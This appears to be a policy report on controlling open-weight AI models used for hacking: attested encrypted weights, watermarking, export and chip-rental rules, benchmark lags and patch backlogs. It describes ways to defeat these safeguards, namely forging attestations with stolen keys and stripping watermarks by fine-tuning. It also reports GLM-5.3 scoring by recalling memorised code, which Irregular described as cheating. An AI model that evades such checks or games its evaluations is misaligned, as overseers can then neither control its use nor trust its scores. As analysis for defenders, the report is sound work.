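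A user can avoid a careful host by choosing a careless one or by running a private copy. Many ordinary businesses run their own copies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a commercial agreement with one, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models, and a criminal's private copy would leave even less evidence of its use.

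### Renting chips

A company that rents out chips knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. It generally doesn't look at what customers run on the chips, because they expect privacy, and confidential computing can make looking impossible. Checks therefore focus on the customer's identity.

The US government already requires such checks for certain chip exports. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, companies seeking licences for these exports must show that the buyer will screen its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access. They must also list remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or owned by companies based there. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia also requires its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their GPU rental business non-Chinese.

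The name on a rental contract may not show who owns the customer. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal between the British company Nscale and a Singaporean firm called Spring for chips in Norway. Spring belongs to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, and accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock-market listing did not directly mention ByteDance. To know who its customers are, a supplier has to trace their ownership, which takes time and cooperation from foreign company registers.

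Customer checks are more likely to catch a company training a new model than a gang running an existing one. An order for 2,000 chips attracts attention, but someone who only wants to run one copy can order ten, as any small start-up might. An attacker can also use a front company or someone else's account, and can move to another supplier if one asks too many questions.

### Weights that unlock only on approved machines

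A developer could avoid some of these problems by sending out encrypted weights. Customers would run the model on their own premises but never hold a readable copy. The method builds on confidential computing and works in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and distributes the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.
2. The customer starts an approved machine. As its chips load each piece of software, they calculate its hash, from the start-up code to the program that runs the model.
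3. The machine signs these hashes with a private key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The signed report, called an attestation, also includes a new random number from the developer's server, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hashes with its list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that machine can read.
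5. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which its owner can't read.

The approved program can contain filters and usage limits, and can block fine-tuning and export of the weights. If the customer changes the program to remove a filter, its hash changes and the server withholds the key. The developer can also make keys expire, for example after a week, and withdraw the model by not renewing them.

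Attestation confirms which software a machine loaded, but it doesn't show that the software is free of bugs. A flaw in the approved program could let a customer read the weights even though every hash matches. Protected memory hides the data, but the hardware's timing, power use and memory access patterns may still reveal something about it. Academic teams have extracted signing keys from processors of this kind by attaching equipment to the memory connections, in some cases for less than $1,000. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can forge an attestation and obtain the weights on an ordinary machine.

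Customers physically have the hardware and can work on it for months, which makes these attacks more practical than in a guarded data centre. Every customer also has the same weights, so one successful attack is enough to leak them. If 200 customers each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Encrypted weights are therefore better suited to a few trusted hospitals, banks or hosting companies than to the public.

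This is restricted distribution of a closed-weight model. The hospital keeps one important benefit of open weights, since its patient records never leave the building. But it can't inspect the model, change it freely, pass it on or rely on having it next year. Researchers need special permission to study the model's internals. If the developer had distributed Fable 5 this way in June, it could have cut off every machine as soon as that machine's keys expired.

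Encryption also has to be applied before release, so it can't help with GLM-5.3. Some researchers propose building checks into chips to block forbidden uses. This would require new chips, manufacturers willing to make them, and a way to recognise forbidden uses even when the user has altered the model. People who own older chips could keep using them.

### Tracing copies

A developer that can't control a copy of its model may still be able to recognise it. Developers can watermark both a model's weights and the text it writes. They can also look for a fingerprint, which is a feature no one added, such as the relationships between the model's weights or its answers to a set of odd questions. An investigator who has a suspect model's weights can compare them directly with the original's, but one who can only send questions to a hosted product has less evidence.

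One common text watermark uses a secret rule to put half the possible tokens on a favoured list, which changes from one token to the next. The program running the model chooses favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. To check a text of $T$ tokens, the investigator counts the favoured ones, $G$, and calculates how far the count is from chance:

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

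In an unmarked text of 200 tokens, about 100 would be favoured. A count of 140 gives a $z$ of about 5.7, which fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would reach by chance. The method needs text with many reasonable choices of wording. It works less well for computer code, where the preceding code often nearly determines the next token, so it is poorly suited to tracing an exploit.

Users who run open weights control the program that chooses the tokens, so they can leave out a watermark that is added at that step. A developer can instead train the model to favour the watermark's tokens by itself, or put the mark in the weights, but users can then try to remove it through fine-tuning. Merging the model with another or distilling it may also weaken the watermark.

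Tracing is most useful when the people involved aren't trying to hide. It could help a company find out that a product it bought contains a renamed Qwen model, or help a developer show that a rival copied its weights. If a developer gives each partner a differently marked copy before the release, it may be able to tell which partner leaked one. This doesn't work for a public download, since everyone gets the same file. If someone used GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital, a mark identifying the model wouldn't show which of the thousands of people with a copy was responsible. Investigators also never see a copy that someone uses in private.

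### Export law and the Fable directive

An export control order took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The jailbreak demonstration the company reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

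The directive stretched the usual meaning of "export". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had long held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American servers but can't download it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing for developing or distributing AI models, according to K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026).

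The directive had an immediate effect because Anthropic ran the only copies. A similar order to Z.ai would not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people had already downloaded. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work after a release, but only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain.

US export rules do little to stop the publication of weights. A January 2025 rule created an export category for the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the category in November 2026. A future licensing system for open weights might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building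 free-speech protections into any such system regardless.

An older article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would require developers to check everyone who wants a copy, which would end open access, and that the controls would still do little about misuse inside the United States.

### The rule on remote access to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved in the opposite direction on hardware. Before November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. BIS said in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was outside its rules, and confirmed this in 2014. A new rule, in force since November 19, is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*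 (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies they own. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. It also applies if the data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Data centres that already had these customers must get a licence within 90 days or face future restrictions. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for many American companies. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American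 AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres with customers in the listed countries must also identify the end users.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

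$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800 \text{ TPP} \qquad\qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

Ten H100s, enough to hold GLM-5.3 at 8 bits, are about 1.3% of the threshold. A Chinese customer could rent enough for about 75 copies without reaching it, and the rule does not cover an attacker based in Europe or the United States. The rule can make it harder to train new large models but barely affects anyone running an existing one.

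Slower training could still help defenders by delaying the next strong open model. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This suggests the rule is having an effect, though the figure doesn't measure how many months developers lost. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies may move training to data centres at home and use overseas ones to run their models.

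They have the chips to do this at home. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has reached China. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, that is about 750,000 chips. The rule may also have pushed hardware onto the resale market. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen vendor said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. A seller called GPU Mart credited the rule with a surge in B300 sales. Sellers have an interest in exaggerating demand, so their accounts are weak evidence of how many chips were sold.

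Chinese developers are also becoming less dependent on Nvidia. Feng reports that Alibaba had Kimi K3 running on its own chips by the time Moonshot published the weights, and that a computing platform using Huawei's chips had also added support for it. Once a model runs well on chips that the United States doesn't control, restrictions on Nvidia do much less to limit who can use it.

### Proposals to ban Chinese models

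In the United States, the debate over open weights has become largely about China. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the White House considered an order in 2025 that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which restricts trade with named organisations, and drafted rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all these efforts, but Kimi K3 revived them in July.

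The administration has not settled on a ban. The framework it agreed for reviewing advanced models is voluntary and explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after their release, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026). In June, the government also delayed adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, although an interagency panel had approved the additions. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes the delay to a wish to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, the government had taken no Entity List action over distillation either, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

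Z.ai's experience suggests that a listing would accomplish less than its supporters hope. Axios' source said that listing a Chinese AI company would effectively cut off American access to its models, but Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. A listing mainly restricts what others may supply to the company. It can make chips harder to get and may scare off business partners, but it doesn't remove weights from the internet.

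A general ban would be hard to enforce for the same reasons that download checks are easy to avoid. Uko (2026) reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make such a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Inspectors would have to find renamed copies on private machines, with no payments to trace. Companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect would probably obey, but people planning a crime would not. A ban could therefore succeed if the aim is to reduce businesses' dependence on Chinese technology, but it would do very little to protect a hospital from an attacker.

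Liability for hosts would be easier to enforce, because large hosting companies are visible and have assets to lose. But the draft order covered breaches of the model's security, not customers' use of the model to attack other people. The order could also make misuse harder to detect, because if American hosts dropped GLM-5.3 to avoid liability, some of their customers would run it privately, where nobody filters or logs the requests. A rule that made hosts liable for failing to screen customers and requests, whatever country the model came from, would give them a reason to keep offering GLM-5.3 with better controls.

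Critics also object that restrictions would protect the leading American companies from competition. David Sacks wrote in July that the biggest closed-model developers, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. Axios' source said that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies had approached the administration with an idea for banning open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, so a ban on Chinese models would remove many of the strongest open ones. Some American businesses would also have to replace models they already use. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system would take six months.

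These objections are stronger against a ban than against safety requirements. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Another article in Just Security proposes allowing any model onto the market, Chinese or American, if it passes a safety assessment. This would treat competitors alike and give Chinese developers a reason to test more before releasing weights. But the proposal depends on developers wanting American customers, and it would not stop people from downloading a model that failed the American assessment but was still available abroad.

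## Measuring how soon open models catch up

Nobody can know in advance how many months will pass before an open-weight model matches today's best closed one, so researchers estimate it from earlier models. They give an open-weight model a test, find the earliest closed-weight model that did at least as well, and subtract the release dates. The result is the lag:

$$L_B(m) = t_m - \min\{\,t_c : S_B(c) \ge S_B(m)\,\}$$

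Here $m$ is the open-weight model, $B$ is the test, $S_B$ is the score on it, $t$ is a release date, and $c$ is any closed-weight model.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On short hacking tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, so its lag was four months. In a long simulated attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so its lag was nearly seven months. Published lags differ mostly because testers chose different tests, ran them differently, and counted from different dates.

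### The UK institute's study

Both results come from the UK AI Security Institute, which compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. It used 70 short tasks that cover skills such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. The institute rates 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for ten years or more. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each.

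GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The institute used these 70 tasks so it could compare the results with older ones. It found the same matches on its full set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens per task.

The long attack takes place in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't the best closed model even then. By the formula above, V4-Pro's lag on this test is at least seven months, so the institute's headline range of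 four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

The institute treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. An attacker could perhaps fix the second problem with better software around the model, in which case the seven-month figure overstates the lag in hacking skill.

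The open models were also much cheaper to use, at the prices their developers advertise:

| Test | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run of the network attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| A short task that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| A short task that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

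The tests gave every model the same number of tokens, but attackers have a budget in dollars. They could attempt a network attack about 71 times with V4-Pro for the price of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts help a lot if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, but hardly at all if it never gets past a certain step.

The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The fall to four to seven months is probably real, but the evidence is weak because the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models. The institute also did the 2025 tests internally, so outsiders can't check them.

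A shorter lag also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. If closed models improve twice as fast and the lag stays at four months, open models end up twice as far behind in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. The institute warned against treating its result as a prediction of whether open models would repeat those jumps.

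### Putting many tests on one scale

CAISI, the US testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, which put it four months behind. It was six months behind in overall ability, where CAISI rated it level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

CAISI gets these matches by combining many tests into one scale, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that

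$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves task } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A program then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. This lets CAISI compare models that weren't all run on the same tests. On its charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has a 91% chance, and one 100 points ahead has a 64% chance.

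The formula implies that a stronger model has better odds on every task. Real models are more uneven, as CAISI's scores for two hacking tests show:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and is scored on how much control its exploit gains, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and slightly behind it on CTF-Archive. Its small deficit there could be chance, but if a single scale described ability on both benchmarks,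 Mythos Preview should have led clearly on both.

Tests that have become too easy can also hide the lag between models. On one set of competition maths problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, so someone who used only that test would find almost no lag. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of tests, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era.

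Public tests can also make open models look better than they are, since developers may train on the questions or on similar ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from the team that runs the WeirdML test, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI software test.

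The WeirdML team also points to an error in the other direction. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly and lower their scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results.

### GLM-5.3's different lags

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, about ten weeks after GLM-5.2. How far behind it was depends on which hacking skill the test measures.

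According to Z.ai's figures in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead of less than one percentage point doesn't mean much, but it implies a lag of about zero in this skill. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

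CAISI's score of 57.2% for Mythos Preview suggests that a closed model had reached GLM-5.3's level on ExploitBench by April, which would make the lag a little under five months. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two testers. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic similarly wrote in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

Z.ai also ran a timed test of how well models build attacks, which Baptista and Chen describe. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 in two hours and 247 in six. The gap grew from 76 tasks to 117, so a short test would make the two models look closer than a long one would.

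The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several dependent stages. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. This suggests that open-weight models lag closed ones by around eight months on long attacks, although Pogorelec doesn't give GPT-5.2's score.

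Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months combines several hacking tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, presents it as the time since the closed frontier stood where GLM-5.3 stands. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind it:

| Model | Released | Epoch's cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 160 |
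| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Later in 2026 | 171 |

Epoch counted back from October, when it published the estimate. When GLM-5.3's weights were released, the first closed models to reach 160 were four to five months old. Epoch's estimate therefore agrees with the UK institute's range much better than it appears to from the headline numbers, and it doesn't show that the lag grew again after July. Epoch also warns that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

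Both ways of counting are useful. The lag at release estimates how long defenders had before attackers got the open model. The lag today compares the best model attackers can download with the best closed one, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

UK AISI and the US CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading closed models.

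| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The average may understate the practical risk, because an attacker may need only one success. If each run independently has a 10% chance of success, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one ($1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$). Ten runs are too few to estimate that chance well, and in a real company the failed runs might alert someone.

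Moonshot published the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of general ability 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. Raschka found lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, so the lag in general ability shows no steady trend.

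Neither CAISI nor the UK institute appears to have published a hacking test of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its lag in general ability is a poor guide to its hacking ability, since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had almost the same general ability in August but very different ExploitBench scores. If Moonshot has trained K3.1 Pro on security tasks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking may already be better than any published test shows.

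### How a bad test setup can hide an ability

Japan's AI Safety Institute initially got a badly wrong result for GLM-5.3, then published how it corrected the error. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 initially averaged 0.61 points out of 16 across all 41 ExploitBench tasks. The older GLM-5.2 had scored 2.80.

GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks, according to the logs. The institute then changed three settings that control whether the model has access to its earlier reasoning and whether its reasoning mode is on. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37, with no change to the weights. A tester who ran only the first round would have reported that GLM-5.3 was worse at hacking than its predecessor.

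After the correction, GLM-5.3 also outscored Opus 4.8, which had 5.22 points. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven tasks, while Kimi K3 had achieved it on none. But the institute changed the settings only for the two GLM models, and CAISI's score for Opus 4.8 was somewhat higher. Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 would have cost about $679, or less than $17 per task.

Even careful testers get different scores for the same model:

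| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | How it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | One attempt per task |
| Japan, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | One attempt per task |
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% | For GLM-5.3, pooled results over three revisions |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% | For GLM-5.3, best of three attempts |

CAISI's 61% is from its September 17 assessment. By that figure, GLM-5.3 did better than Mythos Preview did in July, and its lag on ExploitBench would be less than five months. The difference of nine percentage points between testers is enough to change which closed model GLM-5.3 is judged to have matched, so these tests can measure the lag only to about the nearest month.

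Z.ai's own score falls between the two official ones, which is some reason to trust it, although a developer chooses which tests to publish and how to run them. Z.ai said in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that it had restricted the model's internet access to prevent cheating.

A model tested without internet access can still use code it memorized in training. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, the model used its memory of the original code, which can reveal what the testers changed, in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. This inflates scores for finding new flaws, but closed models do it too, so it wouldn't shorten the measured lag between open and closed models unless open models rely on it more. ExploitBench has a similar weakness because its vulnerabilities are public and a model's training data may include descriptions of them.

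Most of the other errors make open models look further behind than they are. The UK institute made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, and says it probably underestimated them slightly, whereas an attacker can spend months on better tools and further training. CAISI also tested the closed models with their filters turned off, which the public can't do, so the gap is smaller for an attacker than the one CAISI measured.

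Success in these simulations doesn't necessarily mean a model could attack a real company. The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, doesn't penalize models for setting off alarms, and contains an attack path that its designers deliberately built in. ExploitBench tests V8 alone, without the barriers that stop an attack from spreading to the rest of the browser and computer. These simplifications probably make every model look more dangerous than it is, but their effect on the lag is less clear. If closed models are much better at avoiding detection, the real lag is longer than the measured one, but these tests can't show whether that is the case.

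### How much of the lag defenders can use

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores with private models before releasing their closed models. Measuring from those earlier dates would give a longer lag, but defenders can't use a model that nobody outside the company has.

Restricted access also complicates the measurement. Anthropic's first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for nearly five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A hospital outside the programme couldn't use Mythos Preview, and benefited only if a partner found a flaw in software the hospital used, the supplier fixed it and the hospital installed the fix before the end of August.

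Such a hospital should plan for a lag closer to four months than seven. Attackers can choose the open model that is best at the job, so weaker ones matter little. Attackers also don't need a model as good as the best closed one. GLM-5.3 scores lower on ExploitBench, yet it built working exploits from published Firefox fixes, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

People without data-centre chips have to wait longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched leading AI systems within a year. In early 2026 it put the average lag for open models of any size at four months, so a small one could take up to eight months longer. Both figures describe general ability, and small models may take longer to become capable of long attacks. If hacking follows the same pattern, a home computer could run a model like Mythos Preview by about April 2027.

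## Repairing software before attackers have equal models

Four months of lead time help a hospital only if someone finds the flaw in its remote-access software, writes a fix and installs it on the hospital's machines in that time. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but writing and installing fixes still depend mostly on people. Publishing a fix can even increase the risk to machines that don't have it yet, because attackers can read it to learn where the flaw is.

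### From discovery to an installed fix

A model looks for flaws by reading the code, identifying where it might fail and trying to make it crash. Each candidate it finds may be a serious vulnerability, a harmless bug or nothing at all, so somebody has to confirm it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company or an outside security firm reproduces each problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the people who maintain the software.

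The report stays private at first. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic can shorten the 90 days to seven for critical flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to SC Media.

The maintainers write and test a fix, then release it in a new version. Users still have to install that version, and other companies may first have to add it to their own products. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would let an attacker run a convincing fake website for a bank. wolfSSL now has a fix, but a device with the old version stays vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the new one in an update and its owner installs it.

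| Step | What AI can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Search large amounts of code cheaply | Little |
| Confirmation | Write a test that triggers the flaw | People check the result and its severity |
| Private report | Draft the report | Maintainers have to read it, and many have a backlog |
| Fix | Propose a patch | Maintainers review and test it |
| Release | Help with testing | The project's release schedule |
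| Installation | Help automate updates | Restarts, downtime, and machines that someone has to visit |

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models are finding possible flaws faster than people review them. Models found fewer than 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym test at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. By October, Anthropic's scans of open-source software had produced over 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them.

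Anthropic now offers projects a fast track, OSS Scanner, that sends them reports without human review. Projects get the reports sooner, but their maintainers have to do the checking. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

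Models can also write patches. The blogger jyn considers them good at it if they get structured instructions, test their own fixes and review their work several times before a person sees it. A person still needs to review the patches because they can introduce new security problems, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) points out, citing 1Password and Veracode.

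Repairs go much faster when a company is fixing its own code than when the code is open source. Businesses used Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to open source's reliance on volunteers and on private reports between organisations.

### What the repair programmes have found and fixed

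Project Glasswing has two parts, whose results are easy to confuse. Anthropic scans open-source software, while its partners mostly search their own software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that lets outsiders follow the open-source scanning. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's early figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a May post to a security mailing list.

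| Open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched flaws as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched 532 more of these flaws in a little over five months, or about 100 a month. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports that remained in November. The real backlog is smaller, because 3,225 of the reports went out without outside review and may include false alarms. Anthropic also misses some patches that projects publish without an advisory. But between May and November, new reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches.

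Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once "a patch has landed after the report was sent". The patch may not be in a released version yet, and the dashboard doesn't measure how many users have installed it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count, 217 fixes for 37,966 candidate findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, even if they never answered the report. Comparing either number with all 37,966 candidate findings is unfair to the maintainers, who haven't received most of them.

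VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, treats the rise in duplicate findings from 2 to 1,670 between September and November as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while the reports wait. But Anthropic defines a "duplicate" in its ledger as a repeat of another of its own findings.

VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is better founded. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. According to Cornelißen, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be filed as public issues since late October. This saves the maintainers work but lets attackers read about those flaws before they are fixed.

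Cornelißen's own project, KIberschutz, checks every finding and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 96 of them (80%). This suggests that maintainers can act on most reports when the reports are few and well prepared. But KIberschutz is far smaller than Glasswing, so its fix rate may not hold up at a larger scale.

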